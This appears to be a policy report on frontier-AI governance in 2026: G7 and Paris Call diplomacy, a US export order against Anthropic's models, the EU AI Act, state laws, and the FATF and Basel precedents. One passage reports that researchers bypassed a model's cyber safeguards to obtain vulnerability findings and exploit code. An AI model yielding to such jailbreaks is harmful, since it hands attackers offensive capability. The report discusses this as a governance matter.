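The other leaders had a reason to avoid a quarrel with the United States. Days earlier, the US government had cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models, and the allies hoped to regain access, perhaps through a scheme for "trusted partners". Macron called the American order "strictly nationalist", Newsday reported, but Mensch said the lunch did not address it directly. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, even praised American moves to make AI companies act responsibly. She added that both sides would gain if the EU used the best models, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. American influence in the G7 therefore comes from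 control over access to technology that the other members want, as well as from the right to withhold agreement.

At the end of the Evian summit, Macron promised a platform where democracies would define standards for frontier models. The G7 planned a ministerial meeting in September to work out the details.

### The high-level group

By September the American position had hardened. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that on the same day 20 countries, including Canada and Germany, took the opposite position in a joint statement. They wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds. Carney had also spoken to other leaders about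 a "technology stability" board.

France asked the G7 for something more modest, a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about their risks and incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, told the French Senate that she had held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to seek commitments to the group. According to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), a summary of a Politico Europe report, she said she failed because the US government wanted to follow its own approach and was not ready to join a statement with the other six members. It asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment.

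A White House official gave Politico Europe a different explanation, speaking anonymously. The official called the French proposal a vaguely defined framework for cooperation and said the administration was concerned about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official also pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which supposedly brings government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe deployment of models. Its name matches Trump's own wording, since he began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in late September and told federal agencies to do the same a week later. Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) that he had chosen Jay Clayton to lead the force.

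The United States turned France down in both accounts, but the two accounts suggest different ways forward. If timing was the obstacle, as Le Hénanff implies, the talks could succeed once the US government finishes its assessment. If the White House objected to the design, France would need a more precise proposal, and even that might not be enough while the administration prefers a body of its own.

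The digital ministers met online on 20 October, with the United States taking part. A joint declaration would have needed American agreement, so France published the result as a chair's statement. The other six could have issued their own text, but it would not have been a G7 text and would have exposed the split while France still hoped to change the American position.

春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, describes the statement from the Japanese government's provisional translation. The statement's list of dangers includes unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control over a model, a danger the ministers had not mentioned in May. According to the statement, the ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before release. It also records a need for G7 members to coordinate how they identify risks and share information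 about incidents. Under its preferred approach, existing bodies such as the OECD and the international standards organisations would do the practical work in voluntary cooperation with developers.

The statement mentions the high-level group only as one option that members could consider. The group's role is also smaller than the one Le Hénanff described to the Senate. It would help the G7 bodies that already deal with the subject to coordinate, for example when a serious problem develops quickly. There are four such bodies: a working group on digital technology, a working group of cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and central banks, and a cyber group under the foreign ministers.

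This lends some support to the White House's complaint, since adding a coordinating group to four existing channels looks like more bureaucracy. But the four channels answer to different ministries, and a dangerous model could concern all of them at once. The bargaining may also have caused the vagueness. A government that needs unanimity tends to remove whatever the most reluctant member dislikes, and that member can then dismiss what remains as too vague.

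Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* gave a more positive account of the same meeting, reporting that the G7 had agreed to strengthen cooperation and to consider common methods for assessing risk. This is compatible with Le Hénanff's account, because agreeing to consider a method does not commit anyone to using it. The United States may not have been the only member content with a modest result. As 春夏冬 points out, Japan started the Hiroshima process and benefits when the G7 builds on it, whereas a new institution would reopen the question of who leads.

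### The Paris Call

Macron then took the idea outside the G7. On 9 November he brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and by video, and the meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration open to governments, companies and research groups. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes frontier models as crossing national borders, with risks that are "therefore inherently global". Every signatory endorses that description, whereas in the October statement France had attributed a nearly identical sentence to its own presidency and not to the G7 members.

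The signatories made three commitments, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out:

- **Evaluation.** Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The tests will concentrate on loss of control and on misuse, particularly in cybersecurity and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats. The signatories will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
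- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do and which risks they know about, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, create mechanisms for interrupting them and strengthen internal oversight. Policymakers will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.
- **Information.** The signatories will improve early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and will study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

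The Paris Call covers both tasks that France had wanted to give the high-level group. Of the four powers, it does most for the power to obtain information. The Hiroshima questionnaire cannot ensure that a company reports everything, but a whistleblower could tell a government what the company left out. The value of the independent evaluations will depend on who chooses the experts and what they may see. The signatories have yet to write the common framework, and Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that they have no shared limits on risk. The promised interruption mechanism should let a developer switch a model off, but a non-binding declaration cannot give a government the authority to order a shutdown.

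Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed at the launch. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) takes this list from the Canadian prime minister's office. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan among the endorsers, but Japan is not on the Canadian list. The table compares the G7 states.

| G7 state | Who took part on 9 November | Signed at launch |
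| --- | --- | --- |
| France | President Macron, as host | yes |
| Canada | Prime Minister Carney | yes |
| United Kingdom | Prime Minister Andy Burnham | no |
| Japan | Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi | no |
| United States | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | no |
| Germany | no leader on the French presidency's list | no |
| Italy | no leader on the French presidency's list | no |

American refusal cannot fully explain this result, because the Paris Call did not need unanimity and Britain and Japan could have signed without the United States. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Takaichi supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models differently. Burnham offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Both governments may also have wanted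 to avoid annoying the Americans, though neither gave that as a reason.

Ten companies signed the Call: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI did not. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only signatories among the five largest developers, used just under half of that group's computing power at the end of 2025. Google did not sign even though Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had asked for a coalition at Evian. All six of the smaller developers from G7 countries whose heads came to Evian signed. Of those six, only Cohere had filed a Hiroshima report, which requires completing a questionnaire and takes much more work than signing.

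CeSIA, a French AI-safety group, objected that the Paris Call "lacks teeth", according to Stanciuc's report. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews noted that the French presidency's communiqué had neither a timetable nor sanctions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* said it was unclear how well the commitments could work without the United States and China.

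The French presidency defended the Call as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to an international response. That overstates its novelty, since companies had made joint promises in Seoul in 2024. The critics are right about enforcement, but a repository of comparable test results would still help governments that lack this information today. Canada also has a financial interest in one of the companies it has promised to help hold to account. Shortly before signing, its government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, which will make it a shareholder or creditor.

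Two days after the Paris Call, the G7 foreign ministers published their own declaration in Paris. They warned that malicious actors could use AI for cyberattacks and crime, and called for stronger security in AI governance, according to Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026). The G7 could evidently still agree on a text about people who misuse AI, but agreeing on what governments should ask of the companies that build it is much harder.

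### Whether another forum would do better

The case that the G7 has failed is straightforward. Its leaders agreed to impartial evaluations in June, but by November they had created no body to carry them out. Le Hénanff conceded that her efforts had not succeeded. When France then offered a voluntary text with no penalties, only one other G7 government signed it at the launch.

Kirton made the case for the G7 on the eve of the lunch, arguing that American and allied interests were converging because the United States needs its allies' help to protect its computer networks and stay ahead of China, and tech companies would rather not meet eight sets of rules. He also cited the members' compliance with their commitments on AI and quantum from the 2018 and 2025 summits, which averaged 74%, with the United States at 76%. For the wider set of digital commitments made in 2025, the average was 91%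 and the American score was 84%.

These scores cover only promises the United States had already accepted, so they cannot show how it treats proposals it dislikes. The events of October count against Kirton's forecast, at least for now. The shared interests he described brought Trump into talks, but they did not persuade his administration to join a common testing group.

Bitter calls the G7 the primary forum for coordination between leading economies and the most powerful AI companies, but in autumn 2026 the US government, its allies and the developers also had other places to meet. The UN Security Council, of which China is a permanent member, invited major AI companies to speak on 23 September. Bessent, Altman and Amodei all took part in Macron's meeting on 9 November, which was not a G7 meeting. The G7's advantage is that its officials keep meeting between summits, in groups small enough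 to discuss sensitive matters and without China. As Bitter observes, China's exclusion also weakens any claim by the G7 to speak for the world.

Some G7 members are already working together in smaller groups. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) reports that Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security in October. They plan to share sensitive information, hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and explore coordinated evaluations. Le Hénanff said that France would pursue its initiative in Europe with the help of INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and safety. Through such arrangements, governments can do much of the high-level group's intended work without asking for American consent to a text.

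British or French evaluators can test an unreleased American model only if its developer gives them access and the US government does not block it. In June, the US government showed that it can order a developer to cut foreigners off. The promises that OpenAI and Anthropic made in Paris are therefore most valuable when the US government allows the companies to keep them. American consent to the high-level group would have made such access more secure, though the group would still have had no power to stop a release.

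France planned to return to the talks in December, the last month of its presidency. The United States then takes over and can leave the proposal off the agenda for a year. Burnham's plan for the G20 offers another route, but the G20 also works by consensus, and both the United States and China are members.

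## How single governments compel frontier developers

A government can restrain a frontier developer without the G7's agreement if its own law applies to the company. The United States used its authority as Anthropic's home state in June 2026, when the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two of the company's models three days after their release. The EU relies on the market-access rules in its AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against frontier developers since 2 August 2026.

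### The American order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was given only to a small number of organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

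After the government learned of the Amazon report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives its arrival time as 5:21 pm. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The Miami Herald reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

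The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. More time would not have fully solved the problem, because many businesses build a model into their own software, which sends it requests automatically. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreign employee could therefore use a controlled model through an internal tool or an AI agent without logging in to Anthropic's service.

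The worldwide shutdown was a side effect of an order about foreigners. Lutnick could not have used export controls to stop Anthropic from selling Fable 5 to American citizens or from training a successor with American staff. If developers learn to verify nationality, they could obey the next such order by cutting off only foreigners. That would be worse for the allies, because American customers would have much less reason to complain.

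### Whether Commerce had the authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains, but it had not used one on an AI model before.

The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain. Lutnick wrote that officials feared such services might obtain Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw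 risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Export controls are hard to apply to Fable 5 because Anthropic doesn't ship the model to users, who send prompts over the internet and get answers back. Under the export regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot's user receives no such release, since he never sees the source code or the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Commerce took a similar view in three advisory opinions that Mayer Brown cites, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access,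 which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through the chat window, giving them access starts to look like transferring technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A determined engineer can reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

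The order's scope is hard to defend even if access counts as an export. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the concern about foreign spies a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the department, thought the letter was so poorly drafted that it might not cover chatbot access at all.

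Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left the court with much less to decide. Despite the doubts about the order's legality, Anthropic had obeyed it the day it was issued, while publicly disagreeing with it. Almost any company would do the same rather than risk prosecution over how a statute should be interpreted.

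### What the government explained

Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only orally. In Anthropic's own tests, every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result because it wanted its product back, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also said in an open letter to Lutnick that the threat was overstated.

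Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), requests the technical evaluations behind the decision. It also asks whether other models had the same capability, who would decide when access could return, and whether Commerce had followed the process of public notice and consultation between agencies that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies.

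Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place because this kind of letter does not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they did not have to approve the letter that created the licence requirement. Kessler insisted that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and not on "a phone call". That may be true, but nobody can weigh his claim against Anthropic's tests without seeing the assessment.

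One cabinet member stopped a model within hours, without the formal consent of other departments, a court or any ally. This speed would be valuable if a model were helping someone attack a power grid, but the procedure would work just as quickly if the evidence were weak or an administration wanted to punish a company it disliked. The June order came amid months of conflict between Anthropic and the administration over national security and AI safeguards, and the published record does not establish whether the conflict influenced the decision.

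### How access returned

The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, which had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

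Anthropic made concessions in the meantime. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. Anthropic says the classifier works in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming work. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, the case for the original order looks weaker.

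The final letter also let Commerce reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. In September, Lutnick explained the administration's renewed trust in the company by saying "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

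Other developers noticed the order. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Altman's objection to the government "picking the customers". It is hard to call such a request voluntary when the official making it has just used his powers against a company that had not satisfied him.

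By mid-October the administration had still not published its framework for such reviews. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and lists basic points that remain unclear, including which models it covers.

### What became of the "trusted partners"

Several delegations raised the allies' hope of regaining access with Lutnick at the opening dinner of the Evian summit. According to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, the "trusted partners" could be countries or companies. Before the order, Anthropic had given organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos to look for weaknesses in their hospitals, power supplies and other systems, so the allies were partly asking for access they had just lost.

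Lutnick's letter of 26 June then used the phrase more narrowly. The partners Anthropic announced were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. After the controls ended, Anthropic and the administration continued Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive use of Mythos. Anthropic had earlier planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the EU was still negotiating for access in July. Foreign access had come to depend on individual decisions by Anthropic and the US government, and none of these arrangements gave allies a right to it.

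Britain's position got worse in September. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not supply Mythos 5.1. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. But the institute tests models by voluntary agreement, so it could not insist on seeing Mythos 5.1.

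American politicians disagree about this policy. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said in November that the administration should not have withheld Mythos from its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and that Australia should get priority access. A change in US policy could therefore help the allies, but they cannot make that change themselves.

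### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The EU published these duties years before it could enforce them. Each company must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

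The Act puts heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must then test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

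A code of practice, which independent experts drafted with the Commission's support, turns these short legal duties into procedures. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in the summer of 2025. SpaceXAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but Meta still has to show the Commission by some other means that it meets the Act's legal duties.

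The Commission acts through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to:

- demand documents and information from a provider;
- evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access through the model's programming interface or its source code, if the documents are not enough or it needs to investigate a systemic risk;
- require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
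- fine a provider that breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access or ignores a required measure.

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. A company that size could pay the fine, but it would be a substantial loss, and the Commission could also order the model off the European market.

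A fine in the first few months of these new powers would be surprising, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice. A better early sign of enforcement will be whether the AI Office demands access to a model that a developer would prefer not to show. In July, a month before its powers began, the Commission was seeking access to Mythos through talks with Anthropic while using a cybersecurity version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It can now insist on evaluating models on sale in Europe, such as Fable 5. Its claim is much weaker for a model that Anthropic supplies only to American organisations, since that model may not be on the EU market.

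### California, New York and pre-emption

Two American states regulate frontier developers as well. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and send state officials summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report such dangers.

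Under California's SB 53, a developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for not following it. This gives legal force to otherwise voluntary commitments, but it also means that a cautious company takes on stricter duties than a careless one. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes.

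New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither New York's law nor California's allows the state to order a developer to withdraw a model.

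The Trump administration wants federal law to override, or pre-empt, state rules on AI, and many developers would like a single national standard. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains binding unless Congress or a court overrides it. Trahan, who is working on AI legislation with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the administration may change its position now that the Democrats have won a majority in Congress. Congress could still pass a law that imposes real duties on developers and, in exchange, pre-empts state laws.

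### The routes compared

| Power | US export-control order | EU AI Act | California and New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To obtain information | Not in the order itself, though Anthropic promised more access while seeking its end | Yes, documents and access to the model | Published frameworks and incident reports |
| To set a rule | Yes, for one company and without published criteria | Yes, for every provider on the EU market | Partly, since developers write their own frameworks |
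| To check compliance | CAISI tested the safeguards in cooperation with Anthropic | Yes, through the Commission's own evaluations | Mostly through reports and whistleblowers |
| To compel a change or a stop | Yes, within hours and in effect worldwide | Yes, but a stop covers only the EU market | Fines, but no power to withdraw a model |

The EU has the most complete set of powers on paper, but the United States has the only power known to have stopped a frontier model. The American order was also the least suited to finding out whether the model needed to be stopped. A government with both the European Commission's right to examine a model and the US Commerce Department's ability to act the same day would be far better equipped than the EU or the United States is now.

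### The cost of acting separately

A large company can handle many of the differences between rules that people describe as conflicts. A developer that has to report an incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California can meet the shorter deadline and send both states the same facts. OpenAI already uses one document for both California's law and the EU's code.

A developer faces a conflict when one government demands what another forbids. Suppose the Commission orders an evaluation of a model that is subject to an American export control like the one in June. The European evaluators are foreign nationals, so the developer could not give them access without an American licence, but it could be fined under the AI Act for refusing. The company would almost certainly obey the United States, where its executives could be prosecuted. The EU would therefore need American permission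 to carry out this part of the Act, although the Commission's spokesman said in July that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

The developer could avoid the EU's requirements by leaving the European market. In 2024 Meta withheld multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Withdrawal protects Europeans from some direct uses of a model, but they also lose its benefits, and the Commission loses most of its legal power over the developer. The model can still cause harm in Europe if someone elsewhere uses it for a cyberattack. A threat to leave is less credible when the market is large, so Canada could not expect Google to redesign Gemini for it alone, but it might if the EU, Britain and Japan had the same requirements.

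Without such a joint rule, the other G7 members depend on decisions in Washington. They can lose access to a model overnight when the US government acts, and they have little means of stopping a model at its source when it does not. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian developer Cohere, told Axios that governments are deciding to work with the American system where they can and "build around what we can't". Cohere would profit from that policy, but governments whose hospitals and power companies lost access to Mythos in June have their own reason to want it.

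## What would make a G7 standard binding

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all say they want a common standard for frontier models, and by July 2026 each had published a plan for one. Such a standard would bind a developer only if ignoring it left the developer worse off than following it. Governments have achieved this with banking and anti-money-laundering standards without signing a treaty.

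### The executives' plans

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees stockbrokers, is funded by them and answers to a federal agency. The body would choose benchmarks, and a model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it was developed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

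Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants compulsory rules from the start. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be independently tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could run the tests, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, or the government could license private testers. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those four dangers and with protections against political favouritism. The coalition he urged at Evian would coordinate such rules and share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members, each of which would keep its sovereignty.

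On 1 July Altman gave more detail in the Financial Times about the forum he had proposed at Evian. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the United States would lead it, technical experts would take part alongside governments, and it would make AI available to the countries and companies that follow the rules. He based the idea partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the forum as certifying both countries and companies, using access to models and markets as leverage.

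Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all want outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, and they want the United States to lead. They differ most over who could stop a release. Amodei would give the government that power immediately, whereas Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews and later require models to pass them. Altman's forum would depend on its members' willingness to withhold access. The companies also disagree about China. Amodei wants to keep chips from China, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane suggested in May that the country could join a global body, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

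Hassabis's plan attracted the most support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it (Fortune, 2026), and the Trump administration considered an independent regulator of this kind in July (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). But the federal part of the plan then stalled. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies now intend to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027.

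They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which summarises The Information's report, says SAFA would support outside testers, set guidelines for reporting incidents and decide what qualifications auditors need. The planners were still debating whether it should test models itself. The White House had told the companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved.

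Without government backing, SAFA would lack FINRA's power over its industry. A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel it. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves its rules. No law would require Meta or SpaceXAI to join SAFA, so a developer that failed a SAFA test could leave and release its model anyway.

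### What Brookings would add

Brookings advises the G7 to accept the executives' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. Brookings also wants the standards to cover how companies behave in the market. For example, an audit could check whether a developer that controls both models and computing power gives independent app builders fair access to them. Google and Meta donate to Brookings, which says they did not influence the piece.

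The two conditions solve different problems. A consumer group on the drafting committee may notice that a test ignores fraud against the elderly, but it cannot stop a developer that fails the test. For enforcement, Brookings relies on the precedents of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision.

### How the FATF puts pressure on states

G7 leaders founded the FATF at their Paris summit in 1989, together with the European Commission and eight other countries. It has no treaty behind it and cannot fine anyone. Its pressure builds up in five steps:

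1. The members agree on recommendations, now 40 of them, on matters such as how banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments.
2. Each state writes the recommendations into its own law.
3. Experts from other countries evaluate the state. They read its laws, visit its authorities and judge both whether the rules are adequate and whether they work in practice. The FATF publishes their report.
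4. If a state has serious weaknesses and doesn't correct them in time, the FATF puts it on a public list. States on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring. For states on the "black list", such as Iran and North Korea, the FATF calls on other governments to impose stricter checks or countermeasures.
5. Banks elsewhere then treat business with the listed state as riskier. A London bank that handles payments for a bank there may demand more documents, raise its fees or close the account, because its own regulator could punish it for letting criminal money through.

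South Africa was on the grey list from February 2023 to October 2025. Its government changed its laws and stepped up investigations to get off the list, although no foreign body could have ordered it to do so.

Brookings is therefore right that the FATF's standards are not really voluntary, but the pressure is strongest on countries that depend heavily on foreign banks. In 2016 the FATF's evaluators gave the United States their lowest rating, "non-compliant", for the transparency of company ownership. Yet the FATF has never put the United States on either list, and it is hard to imagine the world's banks avoiding the country that issues the dollar. An AI standard would face the same problem from the start, because the United States is both the member that most needs evaluating and the most powerful one.

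### How Basel rules become law

The second precedent, the Basel Committee, dates from the end of 1974, according to its own history. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a somewhat larger set of rich countries than the G7, established it after the West German bank Herstatt collapsed. Brookings wrongly says that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis. Basel III, a new set of rules that G20 leaders endorsed in 2010, followed that crisis. The Committee's earlier origin weakens the case for a quick success at a G7 summit, since supervisors had worked together for more than three decades before they wrote Basel III.

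The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force. Basel III sets a bank's minimum common equity, which is mostly shareholders' money, at 4.5% of its assets, weighted for risk, before any additional buffers. The EU makes such a minimum binding through legislation, and American bank regulators do so by issuing rules after a public consultation. National supervisors then examine banks' books and can restrict dividends or, in the worst case, have a bank closed.

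The Committee also checks whether its members' laws match what they agreed and publishes the results, but it has no penalty for members that fall behind. The EU has postponed its version of new rules on banks' trading risks, partly because the United States had not adopted its own and European banks would have been at a disadvantage. Governments would face similar pressure to wait for each other if they had to impose costly tests on their own AI developers.

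### What the same steps would mean for AI

An AI body modeled on the FATF would have experts evaluate whether states can find out what their developers are doing and stop them when necessary. A state would fail if a developer could legally release a frontier model without an independent test or conceal a serious incident. The United States would probably fail today because its pre-release reviews are voluntary. The White House also does not plan to publish the framework for those reviews, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), so foreign evaluators could not read the rules.

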